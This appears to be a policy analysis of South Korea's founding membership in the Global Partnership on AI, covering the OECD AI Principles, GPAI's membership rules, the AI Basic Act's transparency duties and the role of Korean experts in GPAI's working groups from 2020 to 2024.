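# South Korea as a Founding Member of the Global Partnership on AI

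## How South Korea became a founding member

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible use of AI. It started on 15 June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including South Korea. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* gives its current membership as 46 countries plus the European Union. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) arranged the country's entry and represents it there. In EU law, GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.

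GPAI's founders took their shared values from the earlier AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 countries, including South Korea. Judging South Korea's membership therefore requires knowing what governments are expected to do under those principles and how binding they are.

### The OECD AI Principles

The formal text is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), 42 countries adopted it at the outset, and in June 2019 G20 leaders welcomed AI principles that drew on it.

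The first half concerns everyone who builds, runs or is affected by AI. In the current wording, its five values are:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being:** AI should benefit people and the planet and help reduce inequality.
- **Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy:** this covers non-discrimination, data protection and labour rights, with human oversight as a safeguard.
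- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge a result that harms them.
- **Robustness, security and safety:** systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override or retire them.
- **Accountability:** those who build and run a system answer for it, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks.

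The second half makes five recommendations to governments:

- **Investing in AI research and development:** consider long-term public money for research, open-source tools and open datasets.
- **Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem:** widen access to data, computing power and know-how.
- **Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI:** review existing rules, allow controlled trials and make national approaches work together.
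- **Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation:** train people, and support workers whom AI displaces.
- **International co-operation for trustworthy AI:** share knowledge, promote common technical standards and develop comparable statistics.

Much of the second list is weakly worded. Governments "should consider" public investment, and several items apply only "as appropriate", so some of the recommendations would be hard to fail. The last one includes encouraging international initiatives that involve industry and civil society, so South Korea complied with it in a small way by joining GPAI.

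The Recommendation is also not legally binding. An OECD Decision binds the organisation's members, but a Recommendation is a political commitment, with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them". OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024) argues that this arrangement lets countries fit the principles to their own laws and move at a manageable pace. That may well explain why 47 jurisdictions had signed up by 2024. It also means that a government can fall short of the Principles without breaking any law.

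The OECD AI Principles have changed since South Korea joined GPAI under the 2019 version. In November 2023 the OECD updated its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Principles cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It revised the Principles more broadly on 3 May 2024, adding language on disinformation, deliberate misuse, environmental sustainability, and the need for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. South Korea's conduct today has to be judged against this revised version.

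### Min Wonki's two chairs

South Korea played a larger part than most countries in preparing the Principles. In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group to work out what such principles might contain. The group's more than 50 members came from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it in May.

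Min Wonki, then vice minister at the science ministry, chaired both the body that passed on the draft and the one that received it. The OECD's list of the expert group's participants gives both titles beside Min's name and includes two other South Koreans: Chungwon Lee, who ran the ministry's multilateral cooperation division, and Seongtak Oh of the National Information Society Agency. The expert group was known as AIGO, an acronym the OECD reused in 2022 for its Working Party on AI Governance, a separate and permanent body. Min also led the work on South Korea's national AI strategy, according to *Wonki Min*, a profile from the Washington think tank ITIF.

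South Korean accounts are generous about how much this shaped the text. *Korea Joins as Founding Member of the World's First AI International Consortium*, Jo's report in the newspaper Asia Economy, credited Min with leading the adoption of the Principles. At a 2021 event, South Korea's Vice Minister Cho said the country had "played an important role" in developing them, and cited the two chairs (OECD, 2022). South Korea had paid for the event, and Cho was not a neutral judge. Min undisputedly held both chairs at once, which gave Min real control over the process, but none of these accounts traces a particular clause to Min or to South Korea. The work on the Principles gave South Korea a good reason to want a seat in GPAI, but it came before GPAI existed and should not count as work done as a member.

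### From a study group to a partnership

GPAI grew out of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies that does not include South Korea. In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 7 June 2018), the two governments called for an "international study group" on AI. The group would bring together government experts, scientists, companies and civil society, and would work independently, supported by a small permanent staff.

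By December the study group had been renamed the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published that month, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request. It was modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, a Science|Business article reprinted by WBC-RTI.

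Other governments began to show interest in May 2019. The French government's *Canada and France work with international community to support the responsible use* (2019) listed Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union as interested. South Korea was not on the list, although Min held both chairs when the OECD adopted the Principles less than a week later.

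The United States was the obstacle, because the Trump administration thought the project leaned too far towards regulation and would hold back American companies. When leaders met at Biarritz in August 2019, the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) did no more than "acknowledge" the project, by then called the Global Partnership on AI and described as "an initiative proposed by Canada and France". It also welcomed the OECD's willingness to support the G7's work on AI. That October the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced the practical arrangements. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* lists them as a secretariat at the OECD and two centres of expertise, in Paris and Montreal.

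The United States, initially reluctant, agreed to join in May 2020, after a year of negotiation and changes to the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, described the US condition for joining in WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020): "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". A body that makes neither standards nor policy has few rules its members could break, which matters for any later judgement of South Korea.

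On 28 May 2020 the G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership (G7, 2020). The agreement is the fourth of five items in a declaration about COVID-19, and the pandemic was to be part of GPAI's initial focus. Some press reports treated that day as the launch. The founding members issued their statement on 15 June, and by then the membership had grown well beyond the G7.

### South Korea's entry

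South Korea probably signed up before the G7 ministers met. It told the organisers on the 28th of one month that it wanted to take part, France and Canada approved, and on the 1st of the next month the science ministry announced that the country was on the list of founders. Jo's report, which gives this sequence, does not name the months, but its other details fit 28 April and 1 May 2020 better than 28 May and 1 June. It treats the launch as still some way off, with June as the target, and says that eight countries, including the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, had so far expressed an intention to join as founders. It does not mention the United States. The report also does not date the approval or mention an application or test. GPAI launched on 15 June.

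South Korea asked to join about a year after countries such as India and New Zealand had shown interest, and its request was approved within days. If the April and May dates are right, South Korea did not wait for the United States, whose change of position became public only in the last week of May. Jo's report does not explain the timing.

According to Jo, the ministry wanted South Korea to join so that it could lead international discussion of AI and strengthen its standing in the field. Jung Hee-kwon, a director at the ministry, added a more practical reason, which was that GPAI would let experts from different countries meet and explore ways of working together. The ministry expected them to discuss AI in medicine, data exchange between systems, and transparency. The announcement included no commitment to change South Korean law or policy.

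The ministry's one concrete promise on launch day was to send scientists and engineers from three organisations to the working groups, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea becomes founding member of global AI partnership*. The organisations were the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), the Korea Information Society Development Institute and the telecoms company SK Telecom. Only the later membership lists can show who went.

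### The joint statement of 15 June 2020

Fifteen founding members issued the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020): Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. According to a footnote, the EU's formal accession process was still under way. On the same day, Yonhap incorrectly reported that there were fourteen members, leaving out Italy and naming Slovakia instead of Slovenia.

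The founders committed to "support the responsible and human-centric development and use of AI". They said that this had to respect people's rights and freedoms as well as "our shared democratic values", and referred to the OECD Recommendation for the details. Experts from industry, civil society, government and universities would collaborate on four themes, which were responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They would also look early on at how AI could help with the pandemic. The OECD would host the secretariat, though the paperwork for that was not quite finished. The centres in Montreal and Paris would support the experts' projects, and Canada would host the first annual meeting of experts in December 2020.

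The statement sets no membership fee, reporting duty or minimum number of experts. Members' duties are in GPAI's Terms of Reference. Canada had committed up to C$15 million over five years. The other fourteen members had yet to reveal their contributions, according to the Science|Business article that WBC-RTI reprinted.

### What GPAI was meant to add

The OECD was already working on AI, so the founders had to justify creating a second body. They said GPAI would "bridge the gap between theory and practice". The OECD would continue to write standards and compare national policies, while GPAI's experts would do research and run pilot projects to give the OECD better evidence. In its launch-day release, the OECD (2020) also expected that hosting GPAI's secretariat would help it spread its own standards. The OECD would also be a permanent observer in GPAI's governing bodies.

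The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, made the same distinction at the OECD event in 2021, describing GPAI's work as "applied co-operation projects, pilots and experiments". The science ministry seems to have understood GPAI this way too. Jo's report presents it as the more concrete and practical forum, after years in which discussion between governments had centred on the OECD. This was quite different from the climate-style panel of 2018. Members could help such a body by contributing people and projects, and a government that only attended meetings would add little to what it already did at the OECD.

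### China's absence

China was not among the fifteen founders. It is not an OECD member, but neither are India and Singapore, which were founders. The content of the Principles was not an obvious barrier either, since China belongs to the G20, whose leaders had welcomed a version of them in 2019.

American officials openly linked GPAI to concerns about China. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an op-ed published the day before the G7 ministers met, accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to punish critics of its pandemic response and presented GPAI as a project of democratic countries. Kratsios called the partnership important as a check on China's approach to AI, according to a Bloomberg story published in the South China Morning Post as *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*. France's digital minister, Cédric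 O, had also warned Washington that staying out would help China, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020).

Much of the press took the same view. The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group Seen As A Counter* predicted that Beijing would regard GPAI as a rival setter of standards, which conflicts with Kratsios's assurance that it would set none. The joint statement does not mention China, though the phrase "shared democratic values" excludes it. Neither Jo nor Yonhap reported any comment about China from South Korea's science ministry. Countering China was plainly one reason the United States joined, but there is no good evidence that it motivated South Korea.

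## What membership requires and how to check it

South Korea's membership in GPAI creates no binding rights or obligations in domestic or international law under the *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the GPAI Council approved in Tokyo that November. No court could therefore rule on whether South Korea has been a poor member. Any member can leave by sending the secretariat a letter.

GPAI expects each member government to commit to the shared values, pay an equal share of the secretariat's budget and take part in the Council. The other members can end a government's membership for a serious failure to meet these expectations, but GPAI has no fines or other lesser penalties.

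### Commitment to the shared values

Members "must commit to the advancement of responsible AI" and to the values in the OECD AI Principles. On the narrowest reading, a government does this by endorsing the Principles, which South Korea did a year before GPAI existed. Every member passes this check, so it is not very useful.

A better check is what the government has done at home and abroad. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021), a guide to assessing applicants, has usable questions for this. GPAI asked applicants to name their laws on digital surveillance, privacy, access to public data and digital security, and to provide five years of figures on public spending on AI research and details of controlled trials and worker training. It suggested considering the answers alongside eleven outside measures, including Freedom House's freedom score and an index of AI surveillance, but set no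 pass mark.

The Steering Committee approved this guide in March 2021, nine months after South Korea joined, so it played no part in South Korea's admission. The guide also says that its measures could show the progress of existing members, so it is reasonable to ask the same questions of South Korea now.

A letter of intent from South Korea, if it signed one, would be better evidence still, because it would show exactly what the science ministry promised. The European Union formalised its entry with such a letter, which member states considered in February 2021, according to the Council of the European Union's *Signature of the Letter of Intent for the European Union* (2021).

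### An equal share of the budget

Payment should be the easiest expectation to check, because a government has either paid or not. Each member should commit its share before the end of the preceding year, unless the Council grants an exception. GPAI (2024) put each member's annual contribution at EUR 54,000 in a concept note on the merger. With 29 members, that would have given the secretariat about EUR 1.57 million a year.

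However, GPAI's rules describe the equal shares as "voluntary contributions", so a member that did not pay would have failed to meet the others' expectations but would not have owed them money.

The best proof of payment would be secretariat accounts that list South Korea's contribution, or a matching item in the science ministry's budget. A recorded exception would also settle the matter. The secretariat had to track its budget and report on it, but the Terms of Reference do not require it to publish which members paid. Continued membership does not prove payment, because a missed payment did not automatically end membership.

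### Attendance at the Council

The Council normally met once a year at ministerial level, as the Ministerial Council, and three times at working level, as the Executive Council. Both included representatives of every member, who could attend in person or online. Members were to send a minister, a deputy minister or someone of equivalent rank to the ministerial meeting. The rules set no penalty for absence, so attendance was expected only because the Council consisted of all members and needed them to take part.

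An attendance list or a meeting summary that names the South Korean delegation would show that South Korea attended a Council meeting. GPAI committed to making information on the Council's discussions public, but it allowed summaries that leave out who said what. Such a summary might not show whether South Korea spoke or even attended.

A joint decision is poor evidence that every member attended. The Council voted only when a member objected to a proposal. It could also decide in writing, normally giving members two weeks to object, so ignoring a proposal would have had the same effect as agreeing to it. A statement issued in the name of all members therefore does not show that South Korea helped to write it.

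### What members may do but need not

Most of the practical work was optional. A member government could:

- nominate up to three experts;
- give money to a common pool for projects, or money or other help to a particular project;
- lend staff to the secretariat;
- offer a national AI institute to support a project, if the Council approved;
- stand for a Council chair or a government seat on the Steering Committee.

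A government that did none of this would still have met GPAI's expectations, but it would have contributed very little to a body set up to carry out projects. The options a member took up are therefore a better guide to how useful it was than whether it met the expectations.

A South Korean name on a GPAI working group's list counts as the government's contribution only if the government nominated that person. Experts served as individuals, not as representatives of a country, and did not have to be nationals of a member state. Some nominated themselves. GPAI first accepted experts by that route in 2021, when it took fifteen, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). On launch day, South Korea's science ministry promised experts from three organisations, which was more than the 2022 rules required.

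### How the rules changed between 2020 and 2022

The 2022 rules cannot simply be applied to South Korea's first two years. The original Terms of Reference from 2020 do not appear to be publicly available, and the closest substitutes are the two GPAI documents from 2021. They point to these differences:

| Subject | Rules as described in 2021 | Terms of Reference, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat funding | Mainly voluntary contributions, with no mention of equal shares | Equal shares, still called voluntary contributions |
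| Steering Committee | Five governments and six non-government members | Six governments and six experts |
| Assessment of applicants | Steering Committee | Executive Council, with the Steering Committee free to give its views |
| Council meetings | Ministers or deputy ministers | One ministerial and three working-level meetings a year |

The make-up of the Steering Committee dates from the start, when it had five states and six experts, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. The commitment to shared values is also early, since the 2021 guide lists it among the admission criteria, quoting the Terms of Reference then in force.

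Neither 2021 document mentions an expulsion procedure or the clause on legal obligations. The 2020 rules may have contained both, but that is not a safe assumption. It would also be unfair to fault South Korea for not paying an "equal share" in 2021. GPAI's website is not a reliable guide to the dates either, because its page for countries applying in 2023 still described the older funding and application arrangements.

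The Direction générale des Entreprises' *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, a French discussion draft for the earlier expert panel, would have committed participating countries to take account of the panel's findings and support them. That duty seems to have disappeared before GPAI's launch. Under the 2022 rules, ministers only welcome and discuss the experts' work, so South Korea could ignore a GPAI recommendation without failing in its duties as a member.

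### How GPAI could expel a member

GPAI's 2022 procedure had three steps:

1. **Opening a review.** The Steering Committee or the Executive Council could start one by a simple majority. The question was whether the member was acting consistently with the shared values.
2. **Hearing the member.** GPAI had to inform the government in writing and invite it to submit information for a written report.
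3. **Deciding.** The Ministerial Council considered the report and the member's reply. If two-thirds agreed that the member had not met its commitments, its membership ended.

An expelled government could apply again, and its application was supposed to explain what it had done about the other members' concerns.

GPAI had 29 members before the merger, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. If all of them voted, opening a review would take 15 votes in the Executive Council. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so expelling a member would take 20 votes, and ten members could block it. The Terms of Reference do not specify whether the accused member could vote. Without its vote, opening a review would still take 15 votes, but expulsion would take 19.

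A review was easier to start through the Steering Committee, where seven votes would be enough if all twelve seats were filled. Experts held six of those seats, so together they could open a review with the support of one government, although only ministers could end a membership.

It is unclear whether a member could be expelled for not paying money it owed. A review had to be about values, but the final vote was on the member's "commitments", which could be read more broadly to include payment.

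There is no public record of a review of South Korea or any other member. All fifteen founders were still on the OECD's list of GPAI members in July 2026, so none appears to have been expelled. This is only weak evidence of good conduct. Governments are usually reluctant to formally judge each other, and a review that cleared a member might never have become public.

### A worked check: transparency

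Transparency is a good principle to test because South Korea now has a law that covers it. Under the 2019 wording, which GPAI copied into its rules, those who build and run AI should provide meaningful information so that people have a general understanding of AI, know when they are dealing with it, can understand a result that affects them, and can challenge a result that harms them. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) keeps these aims but calls for an explanation of how a system reached its result only "where feasible and useful".

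South Korea's AI law is the AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

Under Article 31, which contains the main transparency duties, businesses must tell users in advance when a service uses generative or high-impact AI and must label AI-generated content, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, hiring, lending and school assessment.

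This closely matches the second purpose, knowing when one is dealing with AI, but the match is incomplete because the duties fall on businesses that provide AI products or services. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora counts as a user and does not have to label them under the Act.

The match is weaker for people affected by a decision. Article 31 gives them no way to challenge a result, so any help would have to come from the Act's separate rules on high-impact AI. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the science ministry weakened those rules when it wrote the detailed regulations. In Park's account, the law was originally designed to protect "affected persons", but the ministry shifted the protection to "users", including businesses that use AI supplied by others. The rules could then protect a bank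 that bought a loan-scoring system but not the person refused a loan, who is explicitly the concern of the OECD principle. Park's research received funding from the same ministry, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

The penalties are modest. The science minister can investigate a business and order it to stop or correct a violation, and a business that does not comply faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that the ministry can also fine businesses for refusing an inspection or for failing to appoint a representative in South Korea where the Act requires one.

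Even these penalties are mostly on hold for now. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year for fines when it released its draft regulations in November 2025. The period also covers investigations and corrective orders, according to a second briefing by Shin & Kim. The US International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. If the year runs from the day the Act took effect, ordinary enforcement will not begin before 22 January 2027.

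Within days, critics objected to the draft regulations' limited scope, delayed penalties and lack of attention to human rights, and the phrase "effectively unregulated" entered the debate, according to *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025). Civic groups had wanted strict safeguards from the beginning, and Park cites their influence as one reason the Act took the form it did.

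The government answered that the light touch was deliberate. The ministry said that businesses needed time and support to prepare. On the eve of the Act's entry into force, it said that it had kept duties and sanctions to the minimum necessary so that the industry could grow, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The policy is coherent, and under the Principles, governments should also encourage innovation. But the policy does not address the complaint that people harmed by AI decisions have too little protection.

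Eight months after the Act took effect, businesses were still unsure what it required of them. 조 (2026) reported in September, in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, that 212 of 461 online enquiries to the ministry's help desk were about transparency. The Act's wording may also change. 안 (2026) reports, in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, that legislators introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another would extend the definition of high-impact AI to systems that assign work and manage staff. South Korea has written part of the transparency principle into law, but it is too early to know how well the law works.

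### Whether GPAI caused the law

A match between the Act and the Principles does not show that GPAI influenced the Act. South Korea had endorsed the same Principles through the OECD in 2019 and would have been expected to follow them even if GPAI had never existed.

The Act also has better-documented origins. Park describes it as a less strict version of the EU's AI Act, and traces the term "high-impact AI" to a Canadian bill that never became law. The science ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority over AI, and it needed support from civic groups and progressive legislators. Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the National Assembly combined 19 separate bills into the Act.

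The text shows some sign of OECD influence. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying autonomy and adaptability, which is very close to the OECD's definition. But the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same one, so the wording could have come to Korea through the EU law.

Other countries' choices also count against a simple link between GPAI membership and passing a general AI law. Park lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Singapore among the countries that have preferred rules for particular sectors or uses. All five were founding members of GPAI. Peru and Vietnam have passed general AI laws without being members. A stronger case for GPAI's influence would need evidence such as a ministry paper or committee report citing GPAI's work as a reason for a particular clause.

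It is just as hard to prove that South Korea has broken a commitment. The transparency principle is addressed to those who build and run AI, so a company's secrecy is not automatically the government's failure. The recommendations to governments are also softly worded. A government that "should consider" investing in AI research could hold one serious discussion, spend nothing and still claim to have complied. A critic would have to show that it never considered the matter. The phrase "as appropriate" likewise leaves the judgement to the government. A critic would have a stronger case if South Korea acted directly against the Principles, for example by using AI to suppress lawful dissent.

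## South Korea in the working groups and governing bodies, 2020 to 2024

GPAI did its practical work through four groups of outside experts. By 2022 each group had at least one South Korean member, and two of those members had held leading roles. There is much less evidence of the South Korean government's involvement. It never chaired the Council in these years, and the experts' main report on the period names other governments as partners but not South Korea.

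### How a project won approval

Experts proposed projects, and the Steering Committee recommended projects to the Council, which approved them. In early 2021 the data governance group proposed and ranked ideas, published seven concept notes, and combined parts of them into two projects, according to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021). GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which the experts wrote for the Tokyo summit in November 2022, lists the tests a project had to pass, such as being practical and fitting the Council's priorities. For 2023, the groups asked the Council to approve nine continuing projects and eight new ones.

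Approved projects received only modest support. The Montreal centre gave the two data projects "seed funding", and outside institutes did much of the research under the experts' supervision. A project that needed more money, or somewhere to test its ideas, had to find a sponsor. According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, the Montreal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre supported the other two groups.

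A government could therefore influence a project at several points. It could help the Council set priorities, which in 2022 included climate change, health and human rights. If it had a seat on the Steering Committee, it could also help decide which proposals reached the Council, where any member could object. After approval, it could join the project's own steering group, pay to expand the work or test the results in its own country.

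South Korea's Council seat gave it a say in every approval, but silence could count as agreement, so the approvals do not show that it was interested in any particular project.

### What the four groups produced

The groups mostly produced reports and guides, along with some practical tools:

- **Responsible AI** was the largest group, with 64 experts in 2022. It published a climate roadmap for governments, worked with the OECD on measuring AI's environmental footprint, and proposed a way for social media companies to study how their recommendation systems affect users.
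- **Data governance** worked on institutions that manage data on other people's behalf. It also wrote guides to "data justice", meaning fair treatment of the people whom data describes or leaves out, and twelve organisations in low- and middle-income countries helped to test them.
- **The future of work** collected 140 examples of AI in workplaces over three years and wrote ten principles for fair work.
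- **Innovation and commercialisation** built an online portal to help small firms find AI suppliers, and wrote guides to intellectual property.

The reports carry a notice that they reflect the experts' personal opinions and not necessarily the views of GPAI's members.

### The Korean experts

The published lists of individual members include eight experts from South Korean institutions. The latest lists are undated but come from the web pages that GPAI and the OECD kept for the groups around the time of the merger.

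| Expert | Institution | Working group | Lists | Leading role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Oh | KAIST | Responsible AI | 2020, 2022 | Co-chair, pandemic subgroup |
| Seongtak Oh | National Information Society Agency | Data governance | 2021, 2022 | Co-lead, data trusts project |
| SeongWon Park | National Assembly Futures Institute | Future of work | 2022 | None listed |
| Jeon Jeong-Hwa | Korea Institute of Intellectual Property | Innovation and commercialisation | 2022 | None listed |
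| Kyunghoon Kim | Korea Information Society Development Institute | Innovation and commercialisation | 2022 | None listed |
| Mekyung Lee | Korea University | Innovation and commercialisation | 2022, last list | None listed |
| M. Jae Moon | Yonsei University | Data governance | Last list | None listed |
| Seong Oun Hwang | Gachon University | Data governance | Last list | None listed |

At the launch, the science ministry promised that experts from three organisations would join the working groups. The membership lists show that two of them, KAIST and the Korea Information Society Development Institute, had experts in the groups by 2022. Nobody from the third, SK Telecom, is on the 2022 list, although someone could have served and left before then.

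South Korea can take some credit for sending experts, but not for their work. According to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), the founding members chose that group's experts, except those UNESCO recommended, but the experts acted "with full independence". South Korea therefore almost certainly chose Alice Oh. Who nominated the others is less clear, because experts could put themselves forward from 2021. The 2022 list also included six Koreans, twice as many as the new Terms of Reference allowed a government to nominate.

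Alice Oh had the more prominent of the two leading roles. She and Paul Suetens, a Belgian professor, co-chaired the subgroup on AI and the pandemic that GPAI created in July 2020. The subgroup had 21 members and reported to the responsible AI group. GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) describes its first project, a catalogue and assessment of AI tools for fighting COVID-19. The subgroup hired The Future Society, a non-profit, which delivered its study within two months.

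The main obstacles the study found were differing privacy rules, poor data and a lack of public trust. It recommended a shared framework for governing health data and a central website for pandemic research. When the subgroup's members voted on next steps, they favoured the data framework, more public education about tools such as contact-tracing apps, and direct help for projects that could bring quick relief.

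The results fell short of those plans. By late 2022 the experts were turning a catalogue of promising projects into an online database and had begun working with five teams on pandemic modelling. GPAI had merged the subgroup into the responsible AI group in February 2022, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*. Alice Oh was still a member of the larger group but not one of its chairs.

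GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) lists 27 people, none of them from South Korea. A year later, Seongtak Oh was leading the data trusts project with Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge. A data trust manages data for a group of people and gives them a say in how others use it. Two outside bodies, the Open Data Institute and the Aapti Institute, surveyed 45 organisations and researchers working on such schemes. Aapti also reviewed the law in eleven jurisdictions and found that data trusts fit most easily into common-law systems, which already have a well-developed law of trusts. The project then studied possible uses of data trusts among cyclists in London, small farmers in India and climate migrants in Peru.

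The project was Korean-led only in that one of its two leaders, Seongtak Oh, was Korean. The seed money came from Montreal and the extra funding from the British government. Oh worked for a public agency and had served on the expert group that prepared the OECD AI Principles, so the ministry probably supported the appointment, but there is no public proof of this.

South Korea's presence seems to have shrunk by the time of the merger. The last participant list in the OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* includes no South Koreans. GPAI's *Innovation and commercialisation* lists only one, Mekyung Lee, down from three in 2022. The number in data governance rose from one to two, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance*. The total across these three groups fell from five to three, and none of those three is listed as leading a project.

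Some South Koreans, including Yong Lim of Seoul National University and Byoungpil Kim of KAIST, advised the OECD through ONE AI, an expert network separate from GPAI. Their work there should not count as GPAI work. The OECD's *Yong Lim* and *Byoungpil Kim* profiles list both in its Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy.

### Governing roles

Canada, France, Japan and India chaired the Council in turn. India held the chair in 2024, with Serbia next in line. South Korea did not hold the chair until 2026, when it became co-chair with Singapore.

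South Korea was not on the Steering Committee in 2024. The GPAI concept note on the merger lists that year's government members as India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is unclear whether South Korea had a seat in earlier years.

In 2024 South Korea was one of fourteen members of the bureau, or steering body, of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. Sangwon Ko of the Korea Information Society Development Institute has served as one of the working party's vice chairs, according to a biography published by the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. The bureau seat gave South Korea influence over international AI policy, but it held the seat as an OECD member and could have done so without joining GPAI.

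South Korea's attendance at GPAI's annual summits is harder to establish. The summits were held in Montreal (online), Paris, Tokyo and New Delhi between 2020 and 2023. The experts' reports for the first three do not record which governments sent ministers. South Korea may well have attended every summit, but its membership and its experts' work do not prove that it did.

### The comparison with Japan

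Japan, another founding member from East Asia with a large technology industry, did considerably more than South Korea. It hosted the 2022 summit, chaired the Council and sat on the Steering Committee in 2024. It also funded the third Expert Support Centre, at a national research institute in Tokyo. Both countries had seats on the same OECD bureau.

The gap in expert numbers between Japan and South Korea was smaller. The 2022 list has ten experts from Japan and six from South Korea. The last lists for the three groups have six from Japan and three from South Korea, although the data governance group has two South Koreans and nobody from a Japanese institution.

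Japan's experts had more organised support at home, at least on the future of work. The Ema Laboratory, led by group member Arisa Ema, served as secretariat for a Japanese team from 2021 to 2024. In 2022, students in Japan joined those in Canada and Europe in interviewing companies for GPAI. Japan could therefore contribute without relying on one expert to attend meetings. There is no sign of a similar South Korean team.

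Hosting a summit and funding a centre were optional, and most members did neither. But South Korea had said it wanted to lead international discussion of AI, and given that aim, its record before the merger looks weak compared with Japan's.

### The experts' complaint in 2022

GPAI's experts thought that governments in general were doing too little with their work. In the 2022 report, they called a stronger connection between experts and governments their "overarching priority". Their first recommendation was that each member consider which projects to adopt, either by joining a project's steering group or by helping to put its results into practice. Joanna Shields, who chaired the experts' group, urged governments to trust and listen to the experts.

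The report describes the problem politely, but its four examples of successful cooperation with governments involve only two governments, at a time when GPAI had 25 members. Three involved the British government, which backed the work on data trusts, data justice and climate data. The fourth involved Singapore, which helped test ways of sharing data without exposing private information.

The report mentions a few other contributions, such as France, Germany, Poland and Singapore testing the portal for small firms. South Korea appears only in the list of experts at the end. It may have agreed to fund climate projects, since the report says that "several" member countries had done so but does not name them.

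The OECD's archive also links GPAI projects from 2023 and 2024 to many places, including Chile, Colombia, India, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria, but not to South Korea. There is therefore no good evidence that South Korea adopted or funded a GPAI project before the merger. Any unrecorded contribution was probably small.

In 2022 the experts recommended that members consider "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines". Almost any AI policy would satisfy that, so South Korea's AI Basic Act does not count as adopting their advice either.

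### How much influence GPAI had

There appears to be no independent assessment of GPAI's influence before the merger, and the claims that it had influence come from people and organisations involved in it. The OECD makes the boldest claim on its page about the responsible AI group, where it credits the group's social media work with influencing the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima Process, the G7's 2023 effort to agree rules for advanced AI. The page does not identify any clause that changed as a result. If the claim is right, GPAI may have affected South Korean law indirectly, since the AI Basic Act borrowed from the EU's act, but nobody has demonstrated that the group's work changed the EU act or that any such change carried over into South Korea's.

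In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a co-chair of one of the working groups defended GPAI before Canadian MPs, saying that it brought experts and policymakers together to discuss practical uses of AI. As an example, the co-chair cited ten policy recommendations about the 8% of workers whom AI is expected to affect in ways not yet known. The testimony shows that GPAI gave governments specific advice, but not that any government followed it.

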